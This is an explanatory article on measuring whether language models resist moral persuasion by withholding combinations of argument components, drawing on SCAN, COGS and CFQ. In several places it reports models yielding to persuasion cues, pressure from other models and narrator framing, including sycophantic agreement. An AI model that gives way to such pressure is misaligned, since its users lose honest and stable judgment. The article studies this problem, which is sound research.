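# Testing resistance to moral persuasion in AI models with withheld combinations of argument components

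## Background: withheld combinations and moral persuasion

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People ask these models moral questions and may argue back when they dislike the answer. Moral persuasion here means trying to change a model's moral judgment with an argument or some other cue, such as a remark that everyone else disagrees. Moral-argument robustness means changing the judgment when an argument gives good reason to and keeping it when the argument does not.

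Developers who train a model to resist moral persuasion need to find out what the training achieved. One method comes from research on compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The developer breaks arguments into reusable parts, trains the model on every part but withholds some combinations, and then tests the model on those combinations.

### An invented case

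Suppose a developer has 1,000 moral arguments for training a model, each paired with a good reply. Half are analogies about fairness. For example, a manager has let one employee leave early for a football match, so it would be unfair to refuse another who wants to leave early for a concert. A good reply checks whether the two cases are alike in the way that matters (perhaps the second employee has a deadline that afternoon). The other half are slippery-slope arguments about harm, such as the claim that if a doctor tells one comforting lie, she will soon be lying about diagnoses, and patients will die. A good reply to these checks whether each step makes the next one likely.

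After training, the model receives a new argument: leaving a dog in a hot car is cruel because it is like leaving a child in one, which is cruel. This is an analogy about harm. The model has trained on hundreds of analogies and on hundreds of arguments about harm, but never on an argument that combined the two.

A *component* is a reusable part of an argument, here either its inference pattern (analogy, slippery slope) or the moral consideration it appeals to (fairness, harm). A *combination* is a particular set of components used together in one argument. If the patterns label the rows of a table and the considerations label the columns, each combination fills one *cell*:

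| | Fairness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | in training | withheld |
| Slippery slope | withheld | in training |

A model learns from the examples in the *training set*, and the developer then scores it on those in the *test set*. Developers usually create both with a *random split*, which here means shuffling the 1,000 arguments, training on 800 and testing on the other 200. The model has not trained on the exact wording of those 200, but each one is still an analogy about fairness or a slippery slope about harm. It could therefore do very well by comparing the cases whenever an argument mentions fairness and questioning the chain of steps whenever it mentions harm. This crude rule fails on the argument about the dog in the car, which has no chain of steps to question.

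A *held-out combination split* would expose the habit. The developer trains the model on the two filled cells, then tests it on the two withheld ones and on fresh arguments from the filled cells. The *generalization gap* is the score on the fresh arguments minus the score on the withheld combinations. In a made-up example, a model that handles 90% of the fresh arguments well and 60% of the withheld combinations well has a gap of 30 points. A random split would have measured only the 90%.

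Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the conditions down exactly. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of components, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rules for combining them, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of combinations. Then the split must satisfy

$$\mathcal{C}_{train} \cap \mathcal{C}_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{train}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{train}.$$

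No combination appears in both the training set and the test set, but every component and every rule in the test set also appears in training. If a component or rule were missing from training, a failure would be hard to interpret. A model that has never seen a slippery slope argument, for example, may fail on one because that component is new, even if the model is good at combining components it has seen. Fu and Liu's own example uses a toy language of movement commands, in which a model trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and is then tested on "jump twice and turn left".

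This scheme fits moral arguments less well, because a reply to an argument about cruelty has no single correct form, unlike the translation of a movement command into actions. The table above is also too small for real use. With only two cells filled, the training data doesn't settle whether a reply should compare cases because the argument uses an analogy or because it appeals to fairness, so even a very capable learner could reasonably learn the wrong rule. A larger table, with each component in several training cells, would remove this ambiguity.

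### Why train a model on moral arguments

Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across very large text collections, and so acquires its command of language and much general knowledge. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves. It includes imitation of example replies and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The 1,000 arguments of the invented case belong to post-training, where a developer can most easily choose what goes into each cell. Pretraining text very probably already contains analogies about harm, which makes it harder to claim that a combination is new to the model.

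One reason to include moral arguments in post-training is that models should be neither stubborn nor compliant. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, describe the aim as models that can learn from others without simply yielding to them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user seems to think. Another reason is the hope that a model that argues better will also judge better.

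De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested that hope at Google DeepMind. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and posed each under five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the winners. The training looks successful if judged only by the effect of option order. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two options in highly ambiguous scenarios, the trained model reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But on everyday advice posts, it sided with the narrator regardless of which side was narrating almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

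### How easily moral judgments move

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) give the fullest measurement of how presentation affects everyday moral verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Three versions made surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, for instance by retelling the story in the third person. Six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. Four other models then judged every version, choosing among categories such as narrator at fault, other party at fault and everyone at fault. A verdict counts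 as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict over three runs on the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Disagreement across three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
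| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The last column, the study's noise floor, gives the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. It overstates how often a single new run would differ from the majority. For DeepSeek V3, an irrelevant surface edit flipped 8.2% of verdicts, although the noise floor was 13.4%. Surface edits are probably a better baseline for chance. Compared with them, persuasion cues flip about three percentage points more verdicts, a real but modest effect, while a change of narrator flips about seventeen points more.

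Some persuasion cues also moved verdicts against the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question "Am I the asshole", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. Reports that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva are cautious about calling this change a failure, because other people's opinions may be evidence. A flip rate alone cannot distinguish fair updating from being talked round. It also depends heavily on the question format. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, about twice the effect of the persuasion cues,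 so a test of persuasion has to keep the format fixed.

Those cues were single sentences. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested sustained argument. They asked a model for its position, put it through up to ten rounds of conversation with a model from another developer, and asked again. In the debate condition, each model defended a side using any technique. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to persuade the other using an assigned technique: information, values, norms, empathy, or the endorsement of high-status people. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas, based on principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and 30 safety queries, meaning requests that one model would fulfil and another refuse.

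GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debate and in 72.7% after persuasion by information. For DeepSeek V3.1 the figures were 44.4% and 37.8%, for Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9% and 27.2%, and for GPT-OSS-120B 24.4% in both conditions. The results depended less on the technique than on the model; GPT-5 shifted in at least 60% of cases under all five techniques. The changes also extended beyond stated positions. When Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate.

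These percentages pool moral dilemmas with safety queries, so they are not rates of moral persuasion. The main results also don't include how often a model changes its verdict when asked twice with nothing in between, so the share of changes due to chance is unknown. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Still, the studies show that moral verdicts from widely used models could change a good deal, and that the amount varied with the model and the kind of pressure.

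### A general skill or familiar arguments

If a developer responds to such results by training a model on moral arguments, and its flip rate on a fresh test set falls, the model may have acquired a general skill in weighing arguments, or it may have learned responses to the kinds of argument it trained on. Neither study above can distinguish between these explanations, because both tested finished models with no control over what they had been trained on.

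Research on fallacy detection provides good evidence that the second outcome can be mistaken for the first. An *argumentation scheme* is a recurring inference pattern with standard questions that test it. For "argument from expert opinion", one question is whether the person cited is really an expert in the field. A climate argument passes this test if it cites a climatologist, but is a fallacy if it cites a talk-show host. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a classifier on CoCoLoFa, a standard collection of fallacious and non-fallacious comments. The classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of the collection's own valid examples, but 58.9% of the valid arguments that a language model wrote using the same schemes as the fallacies.

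A classifier might label text as fallacious just because a machine wrote it, so as a control, the study had the same generator write valid arguments on the same topics using a different scheme. The classifier gave 85.9% of these the fallacy label associated with the scheme they used, and only 0.4% the label of the fallacy they replaced. It had learned to recognize the kind of argument, but much less about whether the argument was valid.

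In the terms of the invented case, one cell was nearly empty. The collection included every scheme and also included valid comments, but hardly any of the valid comments used one of the schemes. Two annotators checked 183 supposedly valid items from four such collections and found only three that were valid and used a scheme. The ordinary test set had the same gap, so the ordinary score could not reveal it. Singh and colleagues were not studying moral arguments in particular, and their classifier is far smaller than a chatbot, but three general-purpose language models that had never trained on these collections showed the same pattern.

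### What exists and what does not

As of October 2026, no published benchmark appears to apply the full design to moral persuasion, which would mean training a model on every component of a set of moral arguments, withholding some combinations, and testing whether the model responds well to the withheld ones. Several works come close in different ways.

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge combinations of moral acts, but did not study persuasion. They asked ten models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. The sum of a model's ratings of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in its ratings of the pairs of acts. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Every model ranked a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues,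 although the sums were nearly equal. This is some reason to test combinations directly instead of inferring the result from the parts. The researchers did not train any models, so they did not test combinations withheld from training.

Two other works use probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains a probe on three of four ways of constructing a moral contrast and tests it on the fourth. This withholds a kind of sentence from the probe but not from the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that a model's internal representation of a dilemma is only partly made up of its representations of the two moral concerns in conflict. The overlap score averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for pairs of unrelated concerns.

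*ArgBench* (2026) trains models on a range of argumentation tasks and withholds whole tasks, such as writing counterarguments, which is coarser than withholding combinations. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reported no earlier research on how susceptible models are to persuasion by other models in moral contexts. Wang and Koch have since run more controlled experiments on eight models and 78 dilemmas, varying how far an opposing view is from the model's own, who is said to hold it, and how many others share it. On a seven-point scale, models moved 30 to 50% of the way toward a view at most two steps away, but only 7 to 24% of the way toward one four or more steps away. Differences in the rated quality of the arguments explained little of this. One experiment varied the number of opponents and the distance of their views together. But Wang and Koch only tested finished models,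 so they could not withhold combinations from training.

The phrase "moral robustness" also has a different meaning in this literature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* uses it to mean how stable a model's answers to a moral questionnaire are while the model plays assigned characters, with no one arguing with it.

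## How compositional-generalization benchmarks withhold combinations

Researchers developed the design on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, three benchmarks unrelated to morality. In each, a model translates a sentence into a formal notation. A fixed set of rules generates the sentences and their translations, so every sentence has one correct answer and the researchers know which combinations the training set contains. The original experiments used small networks trained only on the benchmark's own examples. The networks' very low scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but researchers still use the benchmarks' methods of splitting data into training and test sets.

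### SCAN

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could do the same. They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions that carry them out. The language has 13 words and six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turn left twice to face backwards, jump, then walk three times.

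A recurrent network reads a command word by word and then produces the actions one by one. The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. Another network, trained on only 4% of the commands, translated about 93% correctly. The test commands did not appear in training, but their parts did, many times and in similar contexts. For example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occurred 83 times in the training set.

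In the test closest to "dax", Lake and Baroni included "jump" in the training set only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared both alone and in every kind of longer command. The test set consisted of the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of them right, even though "jump" on its own made up about 10% of all training presentations.

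When Lake and Baroni withheld the longer commands with "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. They attribute the difference to the outputs in the training data. The action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data still showed how LTURN fits into longer sequences. JUMP occurred only as the translation of "jump", so nothing in the data showed that jumping was the same kind of action as running. The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its closest command scored 0.15.

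Lake and Baroni then added longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The difficulty of a withheld combination therefore depends on how many related combinations are in the training set, and a single score is hard to interpret without that number. A high score also doesn't prove that the network learned a rule. A network that did well on "turn left" translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

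A third split withheld long outputs. The networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%.

Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" test may be too opaque, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" behaves like "walk". In response, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in longer commands. For example, a network might see "jump", "around" and "right" in many training commands but first meet "jump around right" in the test. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that this setup produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, but Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

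### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to natural language. Their models translate English sentences into logical forms, which record who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

$$\text{*cake}(x_4);\ \text{hedgehog}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.agent}(x_2,x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.theme}(x_2,x_4)$$

Here $x_2$ is the act of eating, $x_1$ is the hedgehog that eats, and $x_4$ is the cake it eats. In the training set, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but in test sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", it is the object. Other nouns occur as objects throughout the training set, so the model was trained on both the word and the object role, but not on their combination.

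COGS has 21 kinds of withheld case, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a small Transformer, the type of network that today's chatbots use. The three networks' average accuracy was 96 to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16 to 35% on the withheld cases. On the withheld cases, runs of the same type of network that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

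These averages cover two very different kinds of failure. The hedgehog case puts a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure. In other cases the structure is new. For instance, phrases like "on the plate" always describe the object in the training set, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test set contains "The cake on the table burned", where such a phrase describes the subject. Models did better on new pairings of word and structure, but scored at or near zero on new structures. Raising the number of training examples for each withheld word from one to 100 significantly improved results on the new pairings, but could not help with the new structures. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better.

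The distinction between filling a familiar pattern and building a new structure probably applies to arguments too. An analogy about harm puts a familiar consideration into a familiar pattern, just as a sentence can put "hedgehog" in the object position. An argument that uses an analogy as one step of a slippery slope joins two patterns into a new structure. If a test mixes both kinds of argument, its average score may mostly reflect how many of each the developer included.

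In the standard version of COGS, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, while ordinary nouns occur in many. A model may therefore fail on "The baby liked the hedgehog" because the combination is new or because it has barely learned the word. The large improvement from 100 examples suggests that the word's rarity mattered.

### CFQ and the measurement of divergence

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much the training and test sets differ in their components and, separately, in their combinations. They built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model translates each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes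 `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

Keysers and colleagues propose two principles for a split:

- **Similar component distributions.** Every component in the test set also occurs in the training set, and about as often.
- **Different combination distributions.** The combinations in the test set differ as much as possible from those in the training set.

If the components occur equally often on both sides, a drop in accuracy is hard to blame on a rare word. If the combinations differ strongly, the model can't get far by reusing familiar ones. A simple case, based on their own illustration, has two question patterns and two verbs:

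| | direct | produce |
|---|---|---|
| Who … Inception? | training | test |
| Did Christopher Nolan … Goldfinger? | test | training |

Each pattern appears in half of the training examples and half of the test examples, and so does each verb, but no pairing of pattern and verb occurs in both sets.

To measure how similar two distributions are, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. For an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, its formula is

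$$C_\alpha(P\|Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the distribution in the training set and $Q$ the distribution in the test set. For each item $k$, $p_k$ is its share of the training set and $q_k$ its share of the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Subtracting it from 1 turns similarity into divergence. The items are single components for atom divergence and combinations for compound divergence:

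$$\mathcal{D}_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(P_A\|Q_A), \qquad \mathcal{D}_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(P_C\|Q_C).$$

In the two-by-two case, every component is equally frequent on both sides of the split, so $\mathcal{D}_A = 0$. No combination occurs on both sides, so $\mathcal{D}_C = 1$.

The exponents differ because the two measures have different purposes. For components, the aim is matching frequencies, and $\alpha = 0.5$ treats the training and test sets alike. For combinations, Keysers and colleagues care more about whether the training set contains a combination at all than about how often. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor $p_k^{0.1}$ is zero for an absent combination but rises steeply as soon as there are a few examples. Suppose some of the test combinations leak into the training set of the two-by-two case, in equal numbers for both withheld cells. The compound divergence then changes as follows:

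| Share of training set with test combinations | Divergence with α = 0.1 | Divergence with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.29 |

When withheld combinations make up 1% of the training set, most of the divergence disappears at $\alpha = 0.1$, but the split still looks almost clean at $\alpha = 0.5$. Lake and Baroni's results are a reason to prefer $\alpha = 0.1$, since adding a few dozen "jump" commands to the training set was enough to change the outcome. The same formulas apply to moral arguments once someone has labelled their components.

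The actual calculation for CFQ uses 443 components, which are the rules that generate the questions and queries. The combinations are groups of rules that the generator applied together. Some small combinations nearly always occur inside the same larger one. To avoid counting the same thing twice, Keysers and colleagues give a combination less weight the more predictably it occurs inside a larger one.

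#### Building the split

No simple rule produces a split with exactly the desired divergences, so Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead:

1. Choose target values for atom and compound divergence, and start with an empty training set and an empty test set.
2. Pick the first example at random.
3. Add one example at a time to either the training set or the test set, keeping their sizes in the desired ratio. At each step, choose the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.
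4. At certain steps, remove an example again, so that an early choice doesn't trap the process in a poor solution.

The algorithm makes random choices, so each run gives a different split. For the hardest splits, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, it maximizes compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On CFQ it reached a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length. At 0.7, some combinations still occur on both sides. A reader would have trouble telling the two sides apart. Keysers and colleagues print 20 random questions from each side of one MCD split, and both lists contain the same sorts of question about directors, spouses and producers.

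#### Results

Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network on about 96,000 CFQ questions, and on about 8,000 commands from a re-creation of SCAN.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention (recurrent) | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

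They also built splits with intermediate levels of compound divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (as measured by $R^2$), while differences in the length of questions or queries accounted for only 11 to 22%. This is good evidence that the new combinations caused the difficulty much more than the longer test examples did. On SCAN, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, so a split with low divergence could have failed to reveal the problem.

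One typical failure was on the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", which joins two verbs and two films. The training set has 1,432 questions with joined verbs and 909 with joined objects, but none with both. The model's query left out one of the four links between director and films, namely that the director edited M1. All three types of network failed on this question in every run.

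Keysers and colleagues calculated an atom divergence of 0.08 for SCAN's "jump" split, four times their limit. The divergence is high because "jump" occurs so differently in training and test, which may explain part of the drop to 1.2%. The MCD splits of SCAN removed most of that imbalance, but the Transformer still scored 1.1% on them.

Kim and Linzen object that a split built by optimizing a number may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. If a model fails on an MCD split, a developer learns that new combinations are hard for it, but not which ones or why. In COGS, by contrast, each of the 21 cases has a clear description and never occurs in training, but component frequencies differ between training and test.

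Larger models have since done much better. Fu and Liu trained two pretrained models further on each benchmark, and these averaged 79 to 84% on CFQ's MCD splits, though still only 12 to 23% on SCAN's length split. Specialized methods score nearly perfectly on all three benchmarks, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), they need either extra generated training data or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

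### Compositional support

The conditions that Fu and Liu set out require every component in the test set to occur in training as well. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give a similar condition for probability distributions, called compositional support. Suppose that every example has $K$ slots, such as an inference pattern and a moral consideration, and that $z_k$ is the content of slot $k$. The training distribution $P$ has compositional support with respect to the test distribution $Q$ if

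$$\text{supp}\,P_{z_k} = \text{supp}\,Q_{z_k} \quad \text{for every slot } k.$$

The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur in it, so the equation means that the training and test sets use the same components in each slot. It does not restrict which combinations occur or how often. CFQ's limit on atom divergence is stricter in practice because it also makes the component frequencies match.

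If a component is missing from training, Wiedemer and colleagues call the problem interpolation or extrapolation instead. Whether a test counts as compositional can then depend on how slots are defined. In COGS, the training sentences nest clauses at most two deep, and some test sentences nest them up to twelve deep. If depth is a slot, this is extrapolation, and SCAN's length split raises the same question. Having to extrapolate may be one reason the length split has stayed hard for models that do well on other splits.

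Compositional support makes the test fair, but it doesn't ensure that a model can pass. Wiedemer and colleagues show this with computer-drawn pictures of two simple shapes, one of which can cover part of the other. In the training pictures, one shape stayed at or near a base configuration while the other varied freely. The test covered all pairings of their configurations. An ordinary network reproduced new pictures of the trained kind well ($R^2$ of 0.95), but its $R^2$ over the full range was −0.50, which is worse than always producing the average picture. A network built to draw each shape separately and then overlay them scored 0.95 over the full range.

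Even the second network needed enough variety in its training data. When the two shapes always had similar positions, the front one kept hiding parts of the one behind, and the score over the full range fell to 0.59. Every shape had appeared in training, but some had never been fully visible. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a condition of *sufficient support*, which roughly means that the training combinations must reveal everything about each component. The invented case of analogies and slippery slopes needed a larger table for the same reason.

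Wiedemer and colleagues prove that, under both conditions and some technical assumptions, a model that fits the training data perfectly will also be right on the withheld combinations. The proof assumes that the correct way of combining components, such as overlaying two shapes, is built into the model. They point out that for language, the way components combine is unknown in advance and has to be learned. There is therefore no such guarantee for moral arguments, and a developer has to measure whether a model generalizes.

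### Benchmarks that disagree

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was designed to test. They reversed the task, so that a model translates actions back into commands, and found that models that do well on SCAN do not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, examined the problem on a larger scale. If several benchmarks all measure compositional generalization, they should roughly agree on which models are better at it. The study compared six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, and two sets of questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. The approaches included two pretrained language models, T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which its designers built specifically for compositional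 tasks. Three of the 18 splits show how much the results can differ:

| Approach | COGS, withheld cases | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, first MCD split |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 95.0% | 24.6% |
| BART | 78.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Transformer | 56.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 21.3% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 14.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

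BART is almost level with T5 on COGS but comes last on the first MCD split of SCAN. The bidirectional LSTM ranks fifth on COGS and second on that SCAN split.

Sun and colleagues measured how similarly two splits rank approaches using Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over all pairs of splits was 0.22. Leaving ties aside, two splits therefore agree on which of two approaches is better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Some disagreement is due to chance, because retraining an approach from a different random starting point changes its score, but a split compared with itself across such reruns still averaged 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of different splits reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high agreement.

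The splits disagree partly because they withhold different things, such as long outputs in one case and new pairings in another, but the kind of data seems to matter at least as much. Splits of different datasets that used the same method of withholding agreed at 0.32 on average, slightly less than splits of the same dataset that used different methods (0.38). For length splits alone, which all four datasets have, the average was 0.16. Splits of the two datasets written by people agreed best with each other, at 0.54. This may be because the text is natural, but it may equally be because both datasets involve turning questions into database queries.

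The study has limitations. It compares only six approaches, which form 15 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes $\tau$ by 0.13. On several SCAN splits most approaches score close to zero, so their order there means little, although Sun and colleagues found no relation between average scores and agreement. T5 and BART may also have an advantage because pretraining exposed them to many of the words that the splits withhold. All six approaches are also old by now. None of these limitations makes it likely that the true agreement is high.

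Splits made by the same method can also differ in difficulty. The three MCD splits of CFQ have almost the same compound divergence, between 0.69 and 0.71. The networks tested by Keysers and colleagues scored 29 to 37% on the first split but averaged only 15 to 19% over all three, so they must have scored around 10% on the other two. A researcher who had built only the first split would have reported roughly twice the average accuracy.

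A score on one split is therefore evidence about that split's components, kind of text and withheld combinations. If one method of training a model to handle moral arguments outscores another on a single split, their order could easily reverse when other cells of the table are withheld. Claims about a general skill need several splits, preferably with arguments from more than one source, and repeated training runs for each split. Comparing ordinary and withheld scores within one split is more reliable, because both scores come from the same model and the same kind of data. The networks Keysers and colleagues tested showed a very large gap between these scores on every MCD split, though its size varied.

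## What the components of a moral argument are

SCAN and CFQ generate their examples from written rules, so the components of every example are known. Moral arguments have no such rules, so a developer who wants to withhold combinations has to decide what the components are. Two developers who divide the same arguments differently will end up with different tests.

### One argument taken apart

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her brother now that their father needs an operation. The chatbot advises telling him. She replies:

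> Dad's doctor says she won't know more before Saturday. My brother has his final exam on Friday, and he'd be too upset to study. Waiting until Saturday would spare him that, so it's right to wait.

This short argument has at least six kinds of component, and a writer could replace each of them with something else:

| Kind of component | In this argument | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Inference pattern | From the results of waiting to what is right | From an earlier case: the family held back bad news before his last exam |
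| Moral consideration | Harm: the brother would be upset and might fail | Autonomy: he asked to hear no news from home until after the exam |
| Factual premises | The exam is on Friday; the doctor won't know more before Saturday | The exam is next month |
| Topic | Illness in the family | Job losses at a workplace |
| Appeal to a source | The doctor | A neighbour |
| Place in the conversation | A reply to the chatbot's advice | The woman's opening message |

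Some of these components affect how good the argument is. If the exam is next month, the argument fails, even though its inference pattern and moral consideration stay the same. The doctor is a good source on when there will be news, but has no special authority on whether keeping it from the brother is right. The argument's place in the conversation doesn't affect its quality, so a model that rejects it as an opening message but accepts it as a reply is probably giving way to pushback.

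The inference pattern and the moral consideration are the natural choice for the table's rows and columns, because both recur across topics and a good reply has to consider both. A developer can then spread the other four kinds of component evenly over the cells so that, for example, the analogies aren't all about medicine.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogue more than sixty inference patterns in their book *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). Most of the patterns are defeasible, meaning they give some reason to accept the conclusion but leave it open to rebuttal. Unlike a mathematical proof, the argument for waiting until Saturday becomes weaker if the brother turns out to have asked to be told any news at once.

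Each scheme comes with critical questions about the points where an argument of that kind tends to fail. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) adapts a set of them for a program that writes questions about political debates. For an argument from consequences, the questions are whether the predicted results are likely, whether the argument leaves out other results, and whether it is right to call the results good or bad. The woman would have to say whether her brother really couldn't study, whether he would resent finding out later, and whether a failed exam is worse than a few days of not knowing.

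Critical questions are useful for training because they stay the same when the subject changes. A developer can use them to specify what a model should carry over from one argument to another without specifying what verdict it should reach.

### A six-by-six inventory

The table is limited to six schemes and six considerations because sixty schemes would make it unmanageable. The resulting 36 cells are enough for each component to occur in several training cells while other cells are withheld. The examples below pair each scheme with a different consideration.

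| Scheme | Pattern | Main critical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | A similar case is right or wrong, so this one is too | Are the cases alike in the ways that matter? | Choosing an adult son's career is like choosing his wife: the decision is his (autonomy) |
| Consequences | The act would have good or bad results, so it is right or wrong | How likely are the results, and what others are there? | Cancelling the night bus would strand hospital cleaners, so it is wrong (harm) |
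| Precedent | Someone in charge decided an earlier case this way, so this case calls for the same decision | Was the earlier decision right, and does it cover this case? | Last year's class could resit the test, so this year's should have the same chance (fairness) |
| Slippery slope | One step would lead by stages to something bad, so nobody should take it | Does each step make the next one likely? | A newspaper that tidies up quotations will soon invent them (honesty) |
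| Commitment | A person has accepted a principle, so they should act on it | Did they accept it, and does it apply here? | You said friends stand by each other, so stand by Tom now (loyalty) |
| Exceptional case | A rule usually holds, but something special about this case justifies an exception | Is the special feature real, and does it justify one? | Only winners get medals, but she lost because she stopped to help a fallen runner, so she has earned one (desert) |

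The questions for analogy and consequences follow Favero and colleagues. The other entries are simplified versions of schemes in the same tradition. Among the considerations, *harm* means that someone suffers or ends up worse off, *fairness* means that similar cases are treated alike, and *autonomy* means that people decide about their own lives. *Loyalty* covers special duties to friends, family or a group. *Honesty* is the duty not to deceive, and *desert* is what people have earned by their conduct.

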